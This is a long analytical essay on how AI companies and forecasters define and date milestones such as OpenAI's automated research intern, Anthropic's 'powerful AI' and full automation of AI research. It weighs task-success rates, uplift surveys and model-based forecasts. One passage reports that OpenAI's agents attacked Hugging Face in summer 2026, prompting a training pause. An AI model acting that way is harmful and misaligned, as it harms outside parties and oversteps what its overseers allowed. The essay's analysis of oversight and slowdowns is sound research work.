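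In September OpenAI said its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which gives some support to this more flattering explanation. Grouping the tasks by length removes part of the bias this shift creates, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. It would be surprising if the models had not improved at all over those seven months, but these figures do not show how much of the 23 points comes from the models.

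The unaided rate also depends on how closely researchers supervise their agents. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents running at once. Someone watching four agents will interrupt each of them less often than someone watching one. Some of the interruptions in March were probably unnecessary, and each of those made an otherwise unaided success count as aided. Busier researchers could therefore have raised the unaided rate just by interrupting less often.

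The standard remedy is to give every new model the same tasks. METR does this from outside with publicly available models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The intern at 50% and 80% success

On the most generous reading, a system "can carry out" a three-day task if it has ever finished one. On a strict reading, it has to finish most such tasks alone. Whether a system qualifies, given the published rates, depends heavily on where the threshold is set between these two readings.

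Without human help, the October success rates for tasks of up to eight hours are below 50%. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, which are longer than any in the table above, so their success rates can only be roughly extrapolated. When task length doubled from 2–4 hours to 4–8 hours, the odds of success fell by a little over a third, from 46:54 to 35:65. If the odds keep falling at that rate, agents would complete about 25% of tasks that take one to two working days, and about 18% of tasks that take two to four. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the rates were probably slightly lower in September, when OpenAI made its claim. But the true figure would have to be far above 18% to reach 50%. Even the monitoring work falls one point short of an 80% bar.

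The success rate is higher if people may step in. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed help in October, an unaided success rate of 35% means that over 70% succeeded with or without help. The share needing help had probably fallen by then. If it was 40%, the total would be 58%.

| | Succeeds at least half the time | Succeeds at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
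| A day's task, no help | No (35%) | No |
| A task of a few days, no help | Probably not (perhaps 18%) | Almost certainly not |
| A day's task, help when needed | Probably (58% to over 70%) | Unclear |
| A task of a few days, help when needed | Unknown | Unknown |

The definition seems to be about the last row, which the figures do not settle.

A person can still get several days' work out of agents that usually fail at it alone. Suppose the researcher testing a new mix of practice problems has a job that would take her 24 hours, or three working days, and splits it into eight three-hour pieces. If the agents succeed at 46% of the pieces, she should expect to step in on about four. If she can fix each one in fifteen minutes, she gets three days' work done with about an hour of her time, plus the time to write the instructions and check the results. If she has to do the failed pieces herself,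 she spends 13 hours and saves less than half her time. Both cases count as "human direction", but she would probably call the system a good intern only in the first.

She could also run the job several times. With an 18% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would give her a 63% chance of at least one good result. This assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons, but copies of one model often fail for the same reasons. She would also need an easy way to recognise the good result, and in much of research there isn't one.

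OpenAI's claim is therefore believable if the intern may ask for help whenever it gets stuck, but very probably false, on the published rates, if it has to finish most multi-day tasks alone. Anthropic has a measure that is clearer about supervision. According to The Rundown AI, Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

When OpenAI set the goal, a time horizon of a few days at 50% success on tasks like METR's was only slightly ahead of the existing trend. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the horizon had then doubled every three and a half months, it would have reached about 18 hours, a little over two working days, by early September 2026.

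Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were still completing just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A much older model had reached 50% at that length on METR's tests almost a year earlier. METR's tasks are much tidier, while a task at OpenAI may depend on a huge codebase and on things the researcher forgot to mention. So "a few days at 50%" would be a much harder goal at a company than on a benchmark, and OpenAI never said which it meant.

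The case for the intern is strongest under Pachocki's original description, an AI that significantly speeds up researchers. OpenAI asked people in a survey what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The Rundown AI adds that 101 people took part and that the hypothetical trade was for three months of access.

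If a team with 60% of its people and good agents does as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as productive. This happens to match Greenblatt's private estimate of labour uplift. The calculation probably overstates the uplift, because a manager who had to cut 40% of a team would not start with the most productive people, and a team can cope with being short-staffed more easily for three months than permanently. An uplift well short of 1.7 would still be a significant speed-up, though the automated coder's replacement test requires much more.

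### What the automated AI researcher would do

OpenAI has said less about the 2028 system. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* reports that Pachocki, on the livestream, described a system "capable of autonomously delivering" on large research projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean doing original scientific research from start to finish.

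The name is ambiguous because an "AI researcher" can be an AI that does research or a person who studies AI. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Pachocki as saying that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". The system's research need not be about AI either. Particle.news lists science, software, business and policy among the areas where OpenAI hoped to use it. In March 2026 Pachocki talked to Heaven about "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of many agents.

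By September the description was narrower. OpenAI wrote of a researcher that would "work under human supervision" to advance alignment and deep learning, the technology behind current AI models. Two days later Kahn wrote in Fortune that the 2028 system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's post does not mention setting research questions.

The three systems would differ in how they handled the model that stops too early on long debugging jobs. With an intern, the researcher would decide that the mix of practice problems is worth testing, then ask the agent to build the evaluation or run the comparison. With the system Pachocki described on the livestream, she could say "find out why the model gives up and fix it" and come back weeks later to a finished project. Kahn's system would find the problem itself, judge it more important than the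 other faults it could work on, and begin.

All three could work under human supervision. A doctoral student may choose the question and still have a supervisor who can reject it. OpenAI refers to human "direction" of the intern and "supervision" of the researcher, which suggests that the researcher would have more freedom, but it hasn't explained the difference. Neither word suggests full automation, since a supervisor who catches serious mistakes still contributes something important. OpenAI could reach its 2028 goal without crossing the separate threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

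Choosing the questions would demand far more research taste than carrying out a project that someone else has chosen. The evidence on whether agents have that taste is mostly anecdotal. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

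A few examples from two models don't establish a trend, and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting the idea to running the numbers that prompted it. Still, these examples make the low share of planning in agents' output less reassuring as evidence that agents can't plan. Researchers may be keeping the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust agents with it.

### March 2028 as a goal

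The Information called the livestream dates a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. Altman was more cautious. He said the dates were "plausible", and in a post the next day he called them "internal goals" and warned that "we may totally fail". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* is closer to Altman's wording, saying that the company hopes to have the researcher by March 2028.

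The distinction matters when March 2028 appears in a list beside forecasters' medians. A company can set a goal it is almost sure to meet, or one it expects to miss, perhaps because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. The imaginary forecaster in the first section, whose median was 2029, gave the milestone roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving by March 2028. She could adopt that month as a goal without changing any of her probabilities.

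OpenAI came closer to a forecast about discoveries in *AI progress and recommendations*, from late 2025. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and said it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", while allowing that it could be wrong. This does not give a probability for March 2028 either, because "and beyond" has no end date and a system could make a significant discovery without being able to run a whole research project.

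Announcing the intern on time is only weak evidence that OpenAI will have its researcher on time, because a wide range of systems could meet the intern's definition and the researcher's is even looser. OpenAI could make the researcher goal much more informative by saying in advance how long the projects will be, who will choose the research question, how often the system must succeed, and how many hours of human help each project may use.

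The date also depends on how fast OpenAI decides to go. In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It has promised to slow down or stop again if it cannot make a system safe enough. In an essay published on the same day as the September report, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to Kahn. He also wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research was "not 'getting there'" but doing so in a way that keeps people involved in the improvement. If OpenAI misses March 2028 after a long pause, that will not show that the research was harder to automate than it had thought.

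## Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

OpenAI's automated AI researcher might work only on AI, but Dario Amodei's milestone covers most other intellectual work as well. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do, Amodei (2024) described what he called "powerful AI" and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He prefers his term to AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage.

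### The six properties of powerful AI

Amodei describes powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He says it can, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch. These examples are easier to check than the property itself, but a system could match one of them without having the property. Models have since proved unsolved theorems, and a system could do that while knowing no biology.

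It can also use everything a person working remotely can, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skillfully than the most capable humans. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but managed people badly would therefore not meet the definition.

The autonomy requirement is that the system can finish tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks" alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that these durations could mean the time a person would need or the time the AI spends. Since powerful AI works 10 to 100 times faster than people, an AI working alone for one week might do what would take a person from ten weeks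 to nearly two years.

If Amodei means the time a task would take a human, the trend was on course to reach a week fairly soon. In early 2026 he noted that METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. A 40-hour week is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months if each doubling took four months. But a smart employee would be expected to finish more than half of the assigned work.

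Powerful AI has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs.

The remaining property is that the computing power used to train the model is enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except when it has to wait for the physical world or for other software. Amodei observed in a footnote that the models of 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, so the speed requirement is less demanding than it sounds. The number of copies depends mostly on chips, and he expected large enough clusters by about 2027.

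A million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 50 million people. The definition of a superhuman coder requires only 6,000 copies at a company with 200 research engineers, but they must run on 5% of the company's computing power. Running all of Amodei's millions of copies at once would take up the whole training cluster and leave none of it for experiments, so a company would probably assign far fewer of them to AI research.

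### What the definition leaves out

An AI company could automate its own research with a system that wrote novels badly and knew little biology, but that system would not count as powerful AI. How much later powerful AI arrives because of this extra breadth depends on how evenly AI improves across fields. Amodei thinks that models are advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", which would mean the extra fields add little delay. Greenblatt thinks there could easily be more than a year, and perhaps as many as four years, between automating a company's engineering and reaching powerful AI.

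The definition also describes an extraordinarily able worker but includes no test of whether such workers could replace a company's human staff. A newly arrived Nobel laureate might be a poor substitute for a team that knows why the last three training runs failed. Greenblatt considers the possibility that Amodei meant an AI that could do any single job but could not run a whole company, because it lacked a large staff's variety of thinking. He rejects this reading because it would be a strange use of the word "country". He seems right, but this is an inference about what Amodei meant.

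*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay about the risks, repeats all six properties almost word for word. In it, he also imagines a national security adviser confronting a literal country of 50 million people around 2027, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". His numbers are loose, since he describes AI as hundreds of times faster than people but gives the country only ten cognitive actions for every human one.

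Anthropic had changed the definition more in March 2025, in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anthropic (2025) listed four properties. The list included ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had required a system smarter than them, and it left out the millions of copies and their speed. A single slow copy could satisfy the list, although the submission still compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses.

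### Earliest dates and likely dates

People often quote Amodei as predicting powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, but he and Anthropic have committed to a date much more firmly in some statements than in others.

The 2024 essay gave only an earliest date. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. This is a lower bar than matching a Nobel Prize winner. The following month, in a statement about the Paris AI summit, he gave 2030 as the latest date.

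Anthropic then worded its March 2025 forecast in two ways. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. In a web post about the submission, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written nothing so definite. Greenblatt noticed the mismatch. He also pointed to an unqualified prediction in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which he took to imply a probability of perhaps 80% before January 2029.

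Amodei came closer to giving probabilities in 2026. In January he wrote of a "decent chance" within one to two years. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put about 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years and said his hunch was roughly even odds on one to three years. His main remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) called powerful AI "likely" if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which AI improves as companies add computing power.

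| Date | Statement | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", but "could take much longer" | Earliest |
| January 2025 | "most likely" in 2026–2027, for a lower bar | Likely |
| February 2025 | "possibly by 2026 or 2027", "almost certainly no later than 2030" | Earliest and latest |
| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest |
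| March 2025, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Latest, with no hedge |
| March 2025, web post | "we expect" late 2026 or early 2027 | Likely |
| January 2026 | "decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | Rough probabilities |
| February 2026 | About 90% within ten years, about even odds on one to three | Probabilities |
| June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Likely, with a condition |

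Amodei's earliest date slipped by a year between October 2024 and January 2026. In October 2024 it was the start of 2026, fifteen months away. In January 2026 his estimate was "1–2 years", which meant early 2027 at the soonest. The slip does not show that he was wrong, because the start of 2026 was only the earliest date he gave. His confidence also rose over the same period, from "could" to "decent chance".

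Other people tend to drop the hedges when they repeat the forecast. After the January essay, Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI may arrive "as soon as the next one to two years", which keeps the meaning. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) turned a decent chance into an expectation by describing Amodei's "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses.

Amodei's main argument for early dates is that AI's cognitive abilities have improved smoothly for a decade. In January he argued that if they keep improving at this rate, AI will overtake people at nearly every task within a few years at most. The trend is real, but it does not show where on the curve a model becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

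His other argument is that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on its successors. He thought AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next". This milestone is separate from the "country of geniuses" and much closer to the automation of AI research, and he gave both the same range of dates. In 2024 he had sounded less impressed by self-improvement, expecting it to have a smaller effect than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit progress.

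By September 2026, Amodei was calling exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. His published dates give no length for such a slowdown. Anthropic had not slowed by November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

### The technical date and the economic effects

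All these dates are for when the system first exists. Amodei expects many of the consequences to take longer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treated the arrival of powerful AI as the start of a "5-10 year clock" and guessed that, in that time, biology and medicine would make the progress that human scientists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years.

Amodei was very sceptical that even a country of geniuses could fit a century of biology into one year, because research needs more than intelligence. Even the most intelligent biologist has to wait days for cells to grow, months for animal experiments and often years for human trials.

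He applied the same reasoning to jobs. If AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and become more productive. He thought the human economy might continue to make sense "even a little past" the milestone. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he used the delay to explain how AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years, yet take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

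Low unemployment in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that powerful AI had not arrived. For the automation of AI research, the technical date is the relevant one, because the delay should be much shorter there. AI research involves no cell cultures or clinical trials, and the company that builds the system can immediately use it to develop the next one, though its experiments will still need chips.

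### Greenblatt's steps to March 2027

In November 2025, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast checkable. He first converted the definition into three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- advance AI with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human labour would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

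The first item supplies the replacement test that Amodei left out. Greenblatt considered it the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. He said the forecast would be clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things by the start of July 2027. Because Anthropic's wording varied, he assumed the company meant a probability of about 50% for early 2027.

Waiting until July 2027 would give very little warning if the forecast were right. Anthropic had offered few earlier predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen first if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He began with the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches a comparable level of AI in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought the real world was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to that level of AI, but only 17 months remained until March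 2027, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its length.

His speed-up figures describe research engineering as a whole, including design and meetings. A figure of 2 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast.

| Date | Speed-up | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | (starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Complete most engineering tasks that take a day |
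| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Complete most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| October–November 2026 | Not stated | Usually complete massive projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in C |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Do virtually all research engineering, much faster than people |
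| February 2027 | Not stated | Do virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not stated | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June requires more than three doublings in three months, but even METR's fastest recent trend was one doubling every three and a half months. He also doubted that partial automation would make up the difference, because he estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

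He had some sympathy for the reply that AI could barely do software engineering on its own a year and a half earlier, so a trend fitted to such a short history might be a poor guide. But he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not, even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

### How the steps have fared

The step involving massive, easily checked projects went best. Greenblatt had placed it in October or November 2026, but in April he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI could already often do such work. He expected that by the end of the year AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He also raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just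 under 30%.

The speed-up figures are harder to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. That is more than double the speed-up in Greenblatt's March step. Greenblatt questioned what the number meant in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On the most straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour. Few of the people polled were probably making that comparison. Someone who produces four times as many charts, most of which nobody needed before, is not four times as valuable.

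The June step required a speed-up of almost 3. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, a figure the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise would imply if it were real. In one scenario, extra code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, so researchers shift their time away from coding. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers would produce eight times the code in at most about a third of the time they used to spend coding (8 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.35), and the hours saved would make them 2.75 times as productive overall.

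That would almost meet the June step, but the calculation covers only one scenario. In METR's alternative, AI makes coding only modestly faster, and researchers spend nearly all their time on it because extra code is so useful. Greenblatt's private estimate of labour uplift is lower than 2.75, at 1.7, but it covers research and development as a whole. Engineers probably gain more than other staff, so the true figure for engineering may be between the two.

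AI appears to be well behind schedule on the length of ordinary tasks it can complete. The March step already required AI to complete a majority of day-long tasks, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Anthropic's models may do better, and the tasks that researchers delegate are not a random sample. But the gap between that rate and the September step is still very large, so virtually complete automation of research engineering by the end of December is very unlikely.

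AI has therefore moved faster than the schedule on work that a computer can check, and slower on the mix of tasks engineers face. Greenblatt forecast that by December 2026 the speed-up would be 1.75 times and AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day. The speed-up may turn out too low and the task length slightly too high, but both are much closer to the available evidence than the schedule's figures for the autumn.

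If these steps don't happen on time, that counts mainly against the March 2025 web post. Amodei's "1–2 years" from January 2026 runs until January 2028, and since he gave it only a "decent chance", the estimate could have been reasonable even if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then. A miss would count more clearly against his "very strong chance" over the next few years, or his February 2025 statement that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

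## Full automation of AI research and development

In Greenblatt's schedule, AI is doing virtually all AI research and development one month before powerful AI arrives. People often call that earlier point "full automation", but they use the phrase for at least three different things.

One definition of full automation is that AI can do every research task. Chan and colleagues describe the highest degree of automation as "teams of artificial researchers that carry out all parts of the pipeline", from choosing ideas to analysing results. This definition sets no standard of quality, so an AI that did every step a little worse than a company's staff would still meet it.

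Another definition is that AI working alone outperforms people working alone. Lifland and colleagues use this version in their November 2026 forecast, which depends on whether a company would prefer an all-AI workforce or an all-human one.

The strictest definition is that people no longer add anything to the research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote of an AI "making all human researchers obsolete". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the time until "humans are functionally out of the loop" separately from the time until someone builds a system with particular abilities.

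Suppose a company's researchers make 100 units of progress a month without AI. An AI that can do every task but makes only 60 units alone meets the first condition and fails the other two. If a later AI makes 120 units alone and 150 with the researchers, it passes the replacement test, but firing the researchers would still cut the company's progress by a fifth. Full automation in the strict sense requires that adding the researchers no longer raises the total.

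### The superhuman AI researcher

The definition of "superhuman AI researcher" has changed over time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, defined it as an AI that could do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, while running in 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped both factors of 30 and set out a new test in footnotes. Using 1% of the company's computing power, the AI must have research taste as good as that of a human staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher. It must also be an automated coder, for which the allowance is 5% rather than 1% because companies currently use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments.

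The November 2026 wording is looser. The milestone is now "roughly" the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

The definition therefore now requires far less AI labour. Under the 2025 definition, a company with 200 researchers needed AI labour equal to 180,000 of its best people (200 × 30 × 30). It now needs the equivalent of about 200. The required skill has hardly changed, and may have risen slightly, since the best researchers in the world are presumably better than the best at any one company.

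The December summary also promises more than its footnote requires, since an AI could match a staff of top researchers without making them obsolete.

*AI 2027* put the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027. The forecasters' new date is also in 2027, but it is for an easier milestone, so the two dates are not directly comparable. For coding, their model put the version with the factors of 30 about a year after the version without them. The difference is probably smaller for the researcher, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development much more.

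What separates the researcher from a superhuman coder is mostly research taste. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to close that gap without AI's help and without more chips:

| What the first superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills that cost no more computing power to train than the coder did | 25% | 2 years |
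| Skills that need much more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

If there was a gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, their median estimate for closing it was four years of human work. But they expected the coder to speed up algorithmic progress fivefold and the researcher to speed it up 25-fold. Four years of human work would take about ten months at the first speed and two months at the second. Their simulation, in which the speed rises gradually between the two, gave a median of about four months. Forecasters at FutureSearch gave nearly seven months.

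Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster, but thought the rest of the research would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of five.

### Top-expert-dominating AI

An AI that is superhuman at AI research might be useless at other work, such as tax law. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for general ability, called top-expert-dominating AI, which is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

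The footnoted test from December 2025 is more exact. An AI placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Because there may not be enough chips to do all those jobs at once, it only has to be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

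The forecasters expect this milestone soon after the superhuman AI researcher, since a company could put its AI researchers to work on the missing skills. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this link. AI researchers may need data from other fields, and having more researchers does not necessarily produce that data faster. METR's report on Anthropic, the main evidence behind the November forecast, covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives people who thought progress would stall between the two milestones no reason to change their minds.

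The best reply is that an AI matching the world's top researchers must already be very good at learning unfamiliar things. It would have three months to learn the other jobs, and much of what a tax lawyer knows is written down. This argument seems plausible for many jobs, but less so for jobs where feedback takes years or important knowledge stays inside a firm.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, puts numbers on the disagreement by splitting research taste in two. One part is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model. Researchers learn the answer fairly quickly, so AI can practise. The other part is judging whether a better score means that the model is really better, which is harder to check.

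In the forecasters' model, research taste improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. This is fast, since a researcher three standard deviations above the median is roughly the best out of 700. If both kinds of taste improve at that rate, ronbodkin's model reaches top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the harder kind improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. That slower rate is an assumption, so the result isn't evidence for 2029, but it shows that one barely measured number can move the date by 20 months.

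It is also uncertain how much advances in AI research would speed up further advances. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, if better research taste were the only source of improvement after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. More chips and better coding would also help, so even the median case allows rapid progress for a while.

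### How the forecasters dated the researcher

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's levels of task automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
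| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtering the full AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

The research-taste method estimates when AI will match the best human researchers from how far below them it is and how fast it is catching up. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, which would raise the rate of improvement in taste from three standard deviations a year to about six. At that rate, an AI with the median researcher's taste in September 2026 would take half a year to reach three standard deviations above the median. One that started two standard deviations below the median would take ten months, until July 2027. The method is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that progress continues at its recent speed rather than accelerating further.

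Its weak points are the starting level and the rate of improvement. Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. But choosing between two ideas supplied by someone else is a small part of taste, and OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about their agents' research judgment in November. If the hardest part of taste improves at ronbodkin's slower rate, a rise of three standard deviations takes three years even at the doubled pace.

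Labour uplift gives the latest date in the table. The forecasters extrapolate it exponentially and warn that workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR (2026) survey from May tried to reduce this problem by asking about speed separately from value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The date could also be too late, because the simple extrapolation leaves out AI's growing help in building better AI.

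For the third method, Lifland and colleagues used an Anthropic chart showing how the shares of research and development tasks at various levels of automation had changed over time. Extending those trends gives a date of late 2027, again assuming no further speed-up from automation. But AI presumably took over the easier tasks first, so its past rate of progress may overstate how fast it will automate the rest.

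Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have raised research uplift by a larger factor than the point before, and the index method extrapolates the growth in that factor. It gives December 2027 if self-reported uplift is accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help twelve months earlier. Extrapolating a change in a rate of change requires good data about the past, and here two readings of a single year shift the forecast by five months. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software without more chips, which is one of the main things in dispute.

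The full model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027. Each run draws the uncertain numbers at random and simulates one possible history. The forecasters took the median of only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the speedup they derived from METR's report.

Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs would have survived the filter, because in August even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering is reasonable if the model is right and the world is following one of its rarer paths. But such a big surprise might mean that the model is wrong, in which case its rare paths are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise but reached no strong conclusions.

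The surviving runs are fast partly because, in the median run, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The typical run that met only the November condition had been growing more steeply than those two figures suggest.

The 1.7 depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), points out that the public report also omits the specific evidence against attributing the acceleration to faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli accepts METR's conclusion about training but thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If AI's share were 40% instead of 80%, the 1.7 would fall to about 1.3 or 1.4, and the filter would keep a different and probably slower set of runs.

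All six methods assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That is a large assumption for this group in particular, since the same post urges companies to pause or slow down. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance of the milestone in 2027 without a slowdown. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the 60% to 10%, the overall chance is 47.5% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%). Someone could therefore agree with the forecasters about the technology and still think the milestone probably won't be reached in 2027. Mowshowitz also puts the chance a little under half, though mostly because he doubts the speed of progress.

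### Measuring automation inside a company

Most existing benchmarks test software engineering and say little about choosing ideas. They also leave out the friction of using AI in a real organisation. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 metrics, most of which would come from inside the companies. Several bear directly on full automation:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
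|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Which tasks AI can do | Tests are tidier than real projects |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Which does better on the same work | Trials are slow and usually use short tasks |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still needs people | People may do work that AI could do |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company still wants them | A growing company may hire anyway |
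| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to chips | Chips may simply cost more |
| Lists of what AI may do without permission | How much control people have handed over | A cautious company may restrict a capable AI |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. For example, a company might raise capital's share of its spending from 80% to 90% by buying more chips for training, without automating anything. If its researchers were also spending less time on experiments, and AI were making more of its important decisions, automation would be a much better explanation.

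They expect companies to find headcount, the division of computing power and capital's share fairly easy to track. Researchers' time takes more work to track. Some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

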